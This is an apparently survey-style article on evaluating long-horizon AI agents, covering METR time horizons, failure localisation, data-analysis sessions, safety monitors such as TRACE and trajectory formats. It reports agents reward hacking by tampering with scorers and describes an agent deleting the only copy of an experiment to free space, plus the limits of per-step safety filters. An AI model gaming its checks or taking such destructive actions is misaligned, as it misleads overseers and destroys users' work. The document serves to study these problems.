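Under the formula with b = 0.6, an agent with a 30-hour horizon should solve 63% of sixteen-hour tasks, and one with a 100-hour horizon should solve 83%. If the suite has five such tasks, the second agent should solve only one more than the first on average, which is weak evidence for telling their horizons apart.

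METR had already tried to extend the suite in January 2026, when it released TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. It recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, for example, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. A later correction to the model METR uses to calculate horizons lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

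The expansion helped only briefly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it could only put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the estimates, warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite's tasks.

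It's therefore hard to say whether progress has sped up or slowed down in 2026. On TH1.1, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The new figure of 3.6 months, about 110 days, falls between them, but it comes from different tasks as well as newer models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, cautioned against taking the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. She still concluded in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software forecasts from that January were much too conservative.

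### When the agent cheats

In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The tasks were the same, but the results differed because METR scored cheating in different ways. METR did not consider the figures robust.

Cheating here means reward hacking, such as finding the expected answer or tampering with the scoring program. A tester can count such a run as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at sixteen-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in three and cheats in three. With the slope fixed at 0.6, these attempts alone would give the following horizons:

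| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 4/10 = 40% | 10 hours |
| Leave out | 4/7 = 57% | 22 hours |
| Count as success | 7/10 = 70% | 43 hours |

The horizon more than quadruples even though the agent behaves identically in all three rows. Because the curve is shallow, a moderate change in the success rate corresponds to a big change in task length.

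Counting cheating as failure seems right for anyone who wants to know how often they can use an agent's work, but it may understate the agent's ability, because an agent that cheats might have been able to finish the task honestly. Excluding runs with cheating assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the others. If agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, this removes failures from the data and inflates the horizon. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of ability at the task, though it shows what the results would be with automatic scoring if nobody read the trajectories.

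The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or over 16 months of progress at METR's trend of one doubling every 3.6 months. A developer comparing two versions of an agent would need to apply the same rule to both. They would also need to detect cheating equally well in both, which is harder.

### Errors in the human times

METR uses human performance to set the horizontal position of every task on its curve. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that this data is inadequate because it comes from an "exceedingly small, biased sample" drawn from METR's peers. By METR's own count, five of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1 have measured human times, which supports at least his complaint about the sample's size.

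A consistent error in the human times would change the measured horizons but not how fast they grow. If every human time were too short by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be too short by the same factor. The doubling time would stay the same, because the line through the horizons on a logarithmic graph would move down without changing its slope.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the results by carrying it through the whole calculation. The standard analysis treats each time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed more. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. Assuming a systematic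 error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

This is reassuring about the trend, but stronger people may have done the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data from METR. If so, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks. Correcting them would raise the horizons of recent models more than those of old ones, so the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. Bias in the human sample therefore doesn't necessarily mean that METR exaggerates progress.

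Difficulty may also rise unevenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AIs. Outside that range, each doubling added a nearly constant amount of difficulty. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

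If Fithian's curve is right, and if the noisy estimate for Opus 4.6 is not far off, the graph understates how much progress accelerated after 2024. The horizon rose tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, mostly in the easy stretch. It then rose eighteenfold in the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6, almost all of it in the harder stretch. The curve is also a reason to be careful about extending the trend to tasks that take weeks, since nobody has yet measured how human time relates to AI difficulty for tasks that long. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with each horizon so that readers can see where the relationship stops holding.

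### Benchmark tasks and real work

Witkin's other main objection is that METR's tasks are unrealistic. Much of the evidence comes from METR itself, whose original paper lists systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. A program has to be able to score each solution, which rules out many open-ended tasks. The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few penalize a single mistake. Witkin also notes that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of the tasks.

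METR replied in the paper that agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. If that still holds, messiness lowers the horizon without changing the doubling time, as a constant error in the human times would. But the paper covered models only up to early 2025, and reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks has since become a major source of progress in coding and mathematics. Agents may well have improved faster on those tasks than on messier ones since then.

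Automatic scoring also lets poor work through. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the paper, mentions a later METR study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench repairs that had passed the tests. If reviewers rejected half of all passing solutions regardless of task length, no agent could score above 50%, and every 50% horizon would fall to nearly zero. Rejections are presumably rarer for short tasks, so the real effect should be smaller, but it could still be large.

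The strongest challenge comes from data on work inside AI companies, which the technology writer Ramez Naam compared with benchmark horizons on the day METR published TH2. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Based on benchmarks, he would have expected horizons of about 6 hours at Google and 9 hours at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer than his estimates.

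Naam estimated those expected values from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR did not measure them. He used a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is about 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the gap may therefore come from extending the rule beyond the models it was based on.

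The two kinds of horizon also use different human baselines. METR times a skilled person who is new to the code, and it has acknowledged that an expert who works on the code every day may be up to ten times faster. If Google's and OpenAI's estimates refer to such experts, this could explain a factor of ten in the gap and leave a factor of three or four. Naam knows about the tenfold difference and considers the remaining discrepancy serious. It would matter to a manager deciding which jobs to give an agent.

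OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Placing each figure at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's curve through the two points gives these horizons:

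| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points are too few to test the shape of a curve, and the 80% values are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. Still, the results are close to Naam's estimate, and they suggest why the two sides disagree about similar facts. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's trend but still fast, so agents became much better at long tasks. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because agents were still unreliable on fairly short tasks.

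The kind of work may explain part of this. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. If an agent usually fails at one kind of work even when the tasks are short, giving it shorter tasks won't raise its average success rate to 80%.

Agents have also done badly on real assignments outside the large companies. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work from Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the capabilities index. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Meeting that standard is harder than passing a program's checks, so the finding doesn't contradict METR's results. But it makes it hard to treat a horizon of many hours as the amount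 of office work an agent can take over.

METR doesn't claim that it is. Sydney Von Arx, a member of its technical staff, told MIT Technology Review in a remark Thompson quotes that "people are reading too much into the graph". The judgement tasks in the November update are a more substantial reply, since they measure some of what Witkin and Naam say is missing. They are also less convenient than the original method, because METR's researchers had to score the evaluation designs themselves.

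### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon also leaves out the cost of running the agent, which is no longer small. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and one at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

METR has proposed a second measure, the *expenditure horizon*, which compares how much improvement an agent and a human can produce for the same money. The horizon is the budget above which the human achieves more than the agent. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have made 82 documented improvements and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

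METR priced the human work by interviewing two of the most active contributors and, separately, having Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for every 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, so counting only the successful ones would have greatly underestimated the cost.

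Six models then worked on the March 2026 version of the training program, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

Spending $3,300 on people buys an improvement of about 1.3%, so the best agent was as good value as a person up to that point. With the full $10,000, people would be expected to gain 4%, well over twice Opus 4.8's gain. The agents found some cheap improvements and then largely stopped making progress. A team that could use both should switch to people before the expenditure horizon, once the next dollar spent on the agent brings less improvement than the next dollar spent on a person.

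This method gives credit for partial progress, unlike a pass-or-fail test, and it can't run out of long tasks the way TH1.1 can. However, it depends on an estimate of what the same gain would cost if people did the work, which METR calls very uncertain. If a 1% gain really cost $5,000 with people, an agent that reached 1.5% could cost up to $7,500 without being more expensive than they are. The result also comes from a single project that volunteers had already optimised heavily, where the remaining gains may be unusually hard to find. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original.

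## Studies of where long runs fail

Developers can use a time horizon to estimate roughly how long a task an agent can finish, but not to find which action to fix when it fails. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for that action in 2,518 runs, defining it as the first step at which the agent went wrong. The six general-purpose models they tested found it in fewer than a third of long runs, so the researchers trained a small model to do better. Using that model to choose the best of several finished runs raised agents' success rates, but choosing the best run doesn't require knowing where the others went wrong.

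### Labelling the first mistake

The runs come from three benchmarks. There are 1,851 from TerminalBench, where agents do computer tasks through a command line, 565 from SWE-bench, and 102 from BixBench, where agents analyse biological data. Runs average 33 steps on TerminalBench, 28 on SWE-bench and 10 on BixBench, and the longest run overall has 200.

Harnesses log their runs in different ways, so the researchers rewrote every run as a sequence of steps, each with a thought (the reasoning the model writes before acting), an action and an observation. In one run, the agent had to build a software project and received the observation "No space left on device". To make room, it deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. The run still passed its check, and the benchmark counted the task as solved.

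Under the labelling rules, a step is a mistake if the agent commits to a decision rather than just reading something, the decision is wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it takes the agent off every path that could still solve the task. The last condition can't be meant literally, because agents went on to solve the task in 343 runs that contained a mistake.

The requirement also means that the labels can miss unsafe actions. Deleting the experiment was reckless, but it didn't stop the agent from completing its task, so an annotator could reasonably label the step correct. This seems to have happened often. In a separate safety audit, a language model flagged 65 unsafe actions across the runs, 54% of which were labeled correct. A model trained on these labels would learn to overlook many unsafe actions.

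Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often the two annotators agreed and pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Kappa was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step it was, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is good for such a difficult judgement. However, at least for BixBench, the annotators could see suggestions from a language model. They had instructions to check each step for themselves, but if both leaned on the same suggestions, the true agreement is lower.

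### After the first mistake

Sorting the runs by outcome shows how much of the problem a single mistake can explain. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Rahman and colleagues report, then rounded.

| | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake found | 343 | about 780 |
| No single mistake found | about 810 | 588 |

Agents recovered in about 30% of the runs with an identifiable mistake. In 43% of all failures, nobody could identify a single decisive step because the run deteriorated gradually, so even accurately locating the first mistake can't help with those failures.

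Recovery from mistakes varied greatly between benchmarks. On SWE-bench, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time. On TerminalBench, they usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The researchers attribute this to feedback, since a code repository has tests that expose an error and then confirm the repair. This is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty.

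Surprisingly, within each benchmark, agents that noticed a mistake recovered at nearly the same rate as agents that didn't, with a gap of at most two percentage points. This casts some doubt on the researchers' suggestion that a program could flag mistakes during a run so that the agent can back out. Flags may still help if naming the exact step is more useful than a vague sense of trouble, or if the benefit of noticing is hidden because agents tend to notice the mistakes that are hardest to repair. Researchers could test whether flags help by resuming runs from a snapshot taken just after the mistake, as Safactory's branching allows, and warning the agent in half of them.

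The researchers also conclude that a wrong step makes the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. On SWE-bench, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. On TerminalBench, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

But differences between runs could produce the same numbers even if no mistake affected any other. Suppose 10% of all steps belong to hard runs, where half the steps are wrong, and the other 90% belong to easy runs, where 1% are wrong. A step would then be wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 42.5% of the time after a wrong one, which is almost the pattern on SWE-bench. Zhao's warning about pooled success rates also applies here.

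The controlled experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who inserted the errors themselves, provides better evidence of a causal effect. The content of the runs also suggests that early mistakes lead to later ones. Language models classified all 6,967 mistakes and attributed 65% of faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, to an earlier problem. Faulty actions made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, whereas errors of reasoning and planning made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. A developer who set priorities by counting errors in the logs would therefore focus too much on bad commands instead of the mistaken reasoning that led to them.

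These ten broad categories are more reliable than the 88 specific types. When two models classified the same mistakes, their labels agreed moderately well on the category (κ = 0.66) but poorly on the type (κ = 0.30).

The researchers describe a "failure signature" in which an agent doesn't recover, doesn't notice its mistake and carries on regardless. These occur in 69.5%, 38.5% and 72.6% of runs with a first mistake, respectively, but all three occur together in only 13.7%, less than the 19.4% expected if they were unrelated. The signature is therefore better described as three problems that tend to affect different agents than as a single syndrome. SWE-bench agents tend to miss their mistakes, while TerminalBench agents tend to fail to repair them.

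### Can a model find the mistake?

The TRAVERSE benchmark tests this on 1,423 labelled runs. Each judge read a run and named the first wrong step, or answered that there was none. The table gives the percentage of flawed runs in which each judge named the correct step.

| Judge | SWE-bench | SWE-bench, within three steps | TerminalBench | BixBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 45.8 | 29.9 | 57.9 |
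| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 32.3 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1 | 32.4 | 22.7 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 | 31.5 | 27.7 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 24.6 | 39.5 |

GPT-5.5's 48.7% accuracy within three steps is perhaps the more useful figure, since that is often close enough for a person debugging the run. Opus 4.6's score greatly understates its ability to locate mistakes, because it flagged only 32% of the flawed SWE-bench runs. In the runs it did flag, it named the right step 23% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5.

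Rahman and colleagues say that detecting a flawed run is much easier than finding the mistake in it. They measure detection with the F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged runs that really are flawed) and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

The best F1 scores were 69.9% on SWE-bench and 88.2% on TerminalBench, only slightly higher than a judge would get by flagging every run. About 51% of the SWE-bench runs are flawed, so flagging every run would give a precision of 51%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67.5%. Only GPT-5.5 beat that. On TerminalBench, where 75% of runs are flawed, the same approach would give an F1 of 85.7%, 2.5 points below the best judge. The judges were therefore poor at both jobs on these two benchmarks. They clearly beat the flag-everything baseline only on the short BixBench runs.

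It is also hard to tell how much length matters, because BixBench, where judges did best, has different tasks as well as the shortest runs. The researchers say judges also do worse on longer runs within each benchmark, but their paper has only a placeholder where that chart should be. *AgentProcessBench* found a similar decline on long trajectories, so the claim is probably right.

### Training a small model to judge steps

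Scout, the researchers' own judge, has only 4 billion parameters. The labels mark steps as right or wrong without giving reasons, so the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the labels and had it write an explanation for each step. They kept only the explanations whose verdicts matched the labels. They first trained Scout to imitate these explanations on 1,904 runs. Then they had Scout write its own explanations and trained it on rewards with GRPO, the method Safactory uses to train agents.

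Designing that reward was tricky because most steps are correct. In a run of 30 steps with three mistakes, a judge that calls every step correct will be right 90% of the time and useless. The researchers therefore multiplied two recalls, R_c for the correct steps and R_i for the incorrect ones:

r = 0.7 · R_c · R_i + 0.3 · V,

where V is 1 if Scout is right about whether the run contains a mistake and 0 if not. Calling every step correct gives R_i = 0 and V = 0, so the reward is zero. If Scout catches two of the three mistakes and wrongly flags three of the 27 correct steps, the reward is 0.7 · (24/27) · (2/3) + 0.3, or about 0.71. For a run without mistakes, the product makes no sense, so Scout earns the 0.7 only by calling every step correct.

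This reward does not depend on the order of the mistakes. Scout receives the same 0.71 whether it misses the first mistake or the last, although the aim is to find the first.

The researchers report that, on 258 runs kept out of training, Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger models did. They show this comparison in a chart, without the detailed breakdown they give for the other judges.

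They then used Scout to choose among finished runs. An agent attempts a task several times, Scout estimates the probability that each attempt is correct, and the attempt with the highest estimate becomes the answer. In the other rows of the table, either a different model chooses from the same attempts or Claude Opus 4.6 makes a single attempt.

| How the answer is chosen | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
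|---|---|---|
| One attempt by Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash chooses | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout chooses | 90.2% | 78.0% |

The 8.4-point improvement on Terminal-Bench is large, but the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so it amounts to seven or eight more tasks solved. On SWE-bench Verified, another agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 76.8% in a single attempt, and Scout did only slightly better. Scout had also trained on runs from earlier collections of both benchmarks. The researchers removed overlaps from the 258-run test but don't report doing so for these benchmarks, so Scout may have trained on some of the same tasks. On BixBench, which was entirely new to Scout, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

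These gains don't establish the claim in the paper's title, because the selection uses only Scout's overall verdict on a run, not the location of the mistake. A judge that gave good verdicts but was very poor at locating mistakes might do just as well. Choosing among attempts also requires running the agent several times on each task.

### Resetting a long data analysis

A mistake can remain in the environment after the step that caused it, as a wrong value in a file or variable. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in data analysis, where each question tends to build on earlier answers. Its 68 tasks are based on public notebooks from Kaggle, a data-science website. A task has about 33 questions, or turns, which the agent answers in one session in which its variables persist.

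Models have difficulty keeping track of which definitions apply. A user might define active customers as those with at least 10 sessions, raise the cutoff to 20, ask what would happen with a cutoff of 5, and later return to the original 10. Across five models, average accuracy was 44% on turns that introduced something new, 32% on turns that changed a definition, 29% on hypothetical questions, and 22% on turns that returned to an earlier version.

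The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of questions correctly overall. Accuracy across models fell by almost 47 points between the first tenth of a task and the last. Length may contribute to the drop, but the late questions are probably also harder in themselves. For example, a session can't open with a request to return to an earlier definition.

The agents' failures suggest that errors accumulate. Depending on the model, 52% to 69% of wrong answers came from problems specific to long sessions. Most often, the agent handled the current question properly but used a wrong result from an earlier one. Forgetting relevant information was less common.

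Agents also took fewer steps per turn as a task went on. The average fell by 4.3 from the early to the late stages, a large drop given that the five models averaged fewer than four steps per turn over whole tasks. Xu and colleagues suspect that the agents explored and checked less, which would leave earlier errors uncorrected. But an agent also has less to do once it has loaded and cleaned the data, and taking more steps didn't reliably produce better answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about two and a half times as many steps as GPT-5.4 and was slightly less accurate.

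To test whether starting afresh helps, the researchers cleared all of a GPT-5.4 agent's variables once during each task but left the conversation intact. They compared its accuracy on the remaining turns with its accuracy on the same turns in an uninterrupted session. The reset slightly improved accuracy where the uninterrupted agent had got up to 70% of these turns right, but substantially reduced it where that agent had done better.

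It makes sense that a reset can either help or hurt, because it discards correct and incorrect variables alike and the agent has to rebuild them from the conversation. Suppose the agent rebuilds them correctly 60% of the time. If the old variables had a 20% chance of being correct, the reset raises that chance to 60%, but if they had a 90% chance, the reset lowers it to 60%.

Chance could produce a similar pattern. The researchers grouped tasks by how well the uninterrupted run had gone, then measured the change from that same run. Some runs will have gone badly through bad luck, such as one early slip, and a second attempt at those tasks would tend to go better even without a reset. Second attempts after lucky runs would tend to go worse. Running the uninterrupted version twice would show how much the groups drift towards the average. Without that control, the size of both effects is uncertain.

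The practical problem for developers is that the agent can't detect whether its stored values are wrong. A reset is worthwhile only if a check, such as recomputing a few key values, indicates that they are. Restoring a snapshot from before the error would be better because it keeps the earlier good work, but that requires knowing when the error happened.

### Sessions without resets

Most benchmarks avoid this problem by giving the agent a clean environment for every task, whereas an agent at work may keep the same files, memory and conversation for days. Romain Froger and colleagues tested what difference this makes in *No Reset*, which Voss (2026) describes in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*. They turned two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which everything carries over from one to the next.

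Voss reports that agents that did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable over sequences of tasks as old context, files and errors built up, but doesn't give the size of the drop. This makes it hard to judge how much a conventional score overstates performance in a long session. But *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) reports that research agents generally found useful solutions earlier when their state persisted.

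Froger and colleagues also changed the training. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats each task as a separate run, so an agent isn't penalized for leaving the environment in a bad state. Their method, sequential reinforcement learning, trains on extended sequences, where earlier actions affect what the agent can do later. According to Voss, this made agents more reliable in continuous sessions, and the improvement carried over to kinds of tasks they hadn't trained on. If the gain is large, it would favor training on sessions instead of single tasks, though sessions take longer to collect and make credit assignment harder.

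### Judging the safety of a whole run

None of these methods is designed to catch an agent that completes its task but does harm along the way. In the audit by Rahman and colleagues, 75% of the unsafe actions were irreversible, and a simple search for suspicious text patterns would have missed 77% of them. Between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which language model judged them.

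The usual safeguard is a filter that examines one message or action at a time. It works poorly on long runs, partly because false alarms add up over steps, as they can across DataElf's checkers. If a filter had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless step, independently of the others, it would flag 63% of harmless 100-step runs. To reduce that to 5%, it could flag only about one harmless step in 2,000, and a filter that flags so rarely would miss many real dangers.

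Some dangers aren't visible in any single step. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sparse, delayed and compositional evidence. In its example of sparse evidence, a few lines in a long and mostly ordinary medical discussion reveal that the user wants to fake a fever. Delayed evidence makes sense only alongside something much earlier, as when a request about psychological pressure follows passages on recruiting people and isolating them. Compositional evidence consists of individually harmless pieces that together reveal a danger, such as exaggerated claims about a product, advertising techniques and a plan to reach consumers.

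TRACE summarizes a run only after it has ended. A monitor that took notes during the run would have to decide what to record before knowing what will matter. TRACE adds 16 learned vectors to the end of the run's text and passes everything through a language model, the compressor, so that each vector can incorporate information from any part of the run. The 16 output vectors form a compressed summary, S.

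A second copy of the model, the reader, then receives the full run followed by S. Keeping the full run matters because the summary inevitably loses detail. From the reader's internal state h at the end of this input, TRACE calculates the probability that the run is unsafe,

p = σ(wᵀh),

where w is a list of learned weights and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for its time horizons. During training, the penalty for a wrong answer is

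L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one. If the run is unsafe, an estimate of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 costs 2.30. Nobody tells the compressor which steps are dangerous. It has to discover what is worth keeping from this one number per run.

Hong and colleagues tested TRACE with four base models on three collections of labelled runs. It had the highest accuracy in every combination. With Qwen3-8B, the results were:

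| Method | ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.2% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| AgentAuditor, which looks up safety guidelines | 80.8% | 69.8% | 78.6% |
| MAGE, which keeps notes during the run | 83.1% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| TRACE | 91.6% | 92.1% | 93.4% |

TRACE has a clear advantage on ASSEBench. On the other two benchmarks, it is about one point ahead of MAGE, but MAGE's results vary by around 2.5 points between training runs, so there may be no real difference.

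The LongSafety benchmark provides stronger evidence for compression. As the researchers increased the amount of text from almost nothing to more than 8,000 words, MAGE's safety rate fell from 78% to 55%, while TRACE's fell only from 79% to 76%. One would expect this if note-taking loses early clues. However, 8,000 words is short compared with a run of several hundred tool calls, and the text consists of paragraphs of about 100 words rather than logs and code.

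The researchers also removed the compressed summary, and accuracy on R-Judge fell from 93.4% to 47.9%. They had frozen the reader's original weights, so there was little left to train without the summary. The experiment shows that TRACE depends on its compressor, but ordinary fine-tuning reached 92.4% on the same benchmark with no summary, so other designs can evidently do without one on short runs.

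It's unclear how well these results would carry over to real agents. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their test runs leave out login procedures, rate limits, multiple users and complicated permissions. These details often determine whether an action is dangerous. For example, deleting a directory may be routine when its owner does it but disastrous when anyone else does. Danger may also be easier to spot in written scenarios than in real logs, and a classifier can learn the style of the scenarios instead of learning to recognize the risk.

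Unsafe runs are also much rarer in practice than in a benchmark. Suppose one run in 100 is unsafe, and a detector correctly classifies 92% of safe runs and 92% of unsafe ones. Of 10,000 runs, it would correctly flag 92 and wrongly flag 792, so about nine alarms in ten would be false.

A safe-or-unsafe label is little help to the person investigating those alarms, because it treats an overwritten temporary file and a destroyed database alike and doesn't identify the step responsible. The label also depends on how strict the annotators were, and the researchers used the looser of ASSEBench's labelling standards. TRACE's summary can't explain an alarm either, because people can't read it. Since TRACE gives its verdict only after reading the whole run, it could help developers remove dangerous runs from training data, but it would have flagged the deleted experiment too late to save it. The researchers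 leave detection during a run to future work.

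## TerminalHorizon and CoEvolve, two ways to produce training trajectories

Scout and TRACE sort existing runs. Training an agent for long work also requires long tasks, which people are slow to write. Two projects from AMAP, Alibaba's mapping business, have language models write the tasks instead. TerminalHorizon (October 2026) builds a fixed collection of long command-line tasks and records a strong model attempting them. CoEvolve, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, writes new tasks during training, aimed at what the agent currently gets wrong. Agents improved in both projects, but no experiment measures the effects of TerminalHorizon's two stages separately, and only a small part of CoEvolve's improvement comes from aiming tasks at the agent's current mistakes.

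### What a stored run needs

A trajectory is most valuable when people other than its producers can use it later. For the login bug, a complete record might look like this:

| Field | Example | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Text of the bug report, version 3 | Testing a new agent on the same task |
| Environment image | Hash of the container with the repository | Rerunning the task, because the files may have changed |
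| Model and harness versions | Model 12, harness 2.1 | Measuring staleness, or telling which of the two caused a failure |
| Actions and observations | "Run tests", "null password accepted", and so on | Training by imitation, or finding the first mistake |
| Reward | 1, from verifier version 4 | Reinforcement learning |
| Outcome | Stopped normally, both login tests pass | Telling a wrong repair from a crashed sandbox |
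| Provenance | Bug from a public repository, run by a teacher model | Checking for leaked test tasks, or removing a bad source |
| Privacy status | No customer data, cleared for training | Sharing the run or training on it safely |

Reward and outcome contain overlapping information, but the reward can be 0 for both a wrong repair and a crashed sandbox. If training treats these two cases the same way, it will make the actions before the crash less likely, even if they were good.

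Agent frameworks store all this in very different ways. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) lists tool calls, dialogue messages, reasoning traces and memory records among the formats in use. It converts each run into an ordered list of texts labelled with roles such as user or tool. Annotators can use these lists to mark errors in runs from several benchmarks, but the lists don't contain enough information to run the tasks again.

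Harbor, a framework for testing agents, has a more ambitious standard, the *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, meant for debugging and for both main kinds of training. Harbor also keeps each agent's own log. According to Harbor, that log is complete but works only with that agent, while Harbor can convert an ATIF file for use with another. Transluce's *Harbor*, a guide to importing these runs, shows that the verifier's output and the configuration are stored elsewhere in the run's folder. Anyone sharing a run should therefore share the whole folder.

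Even a complete chronological log can leave unclear which results depended on which. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) turns logs into graphs that link each tool call to the data it read and produced. That could help with the failures in LongDS-Bench, where agents kept using a wrong earlier result. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to producing trajectories from video tutorials. Each step records how the pipeline chose the screenshot and located the button, so developers can filter out doubtful steps without rerunning the pipeline.

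*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) proposes protecting privacy by storing references to prompts and tool results instead of their text. The owner of the text could then restrict or delete it in one place. But deleting it would make the run useless for further training, and wouldn't affect models already trained on it.

### One format for thirteen datasets

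In *Agent Data Protocol*, Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025) proposed a format, ADP, for combining existing public data. It represents a run as an identifier, an alternating list of actions and observations, and a free-form field for other details. An action is a function call, a piece of code or a message, and an observation is text or a web page.

Converting 13 datasets to ADP and translating ADP for three harnesses took 13 + 3 = 16 programs, instead of the 13 × 3 = 39 needed to translate every dataset directly for every harness.

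Models fine-tuned on the combined data improved by about 20% on average over their base models on tests of coding, browsing, research and tool use. This gain mostly reflects the value of the training data, which would be the same in any format that held the same information. Training on the mixture also beat training on individual datasets, and this result is more relevant to the format because a common format makes such mixtures practical.

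The collection has 1.3 million trajectories, but few are long. Song and colleagues report an average of 10.1 turns, which counts every dataset equally. The average per trajectory is about 1.8 turns, because one dataset, Orca AgentInstruct, supplies about 83% of the trajectories and averages only 1.3 turns. ADP also has no dedicated fields for the reward, the environment image or the model version, so it suits imitation learning better than reinforcement learning or retesting.

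### How TerminalHorizon builds a task

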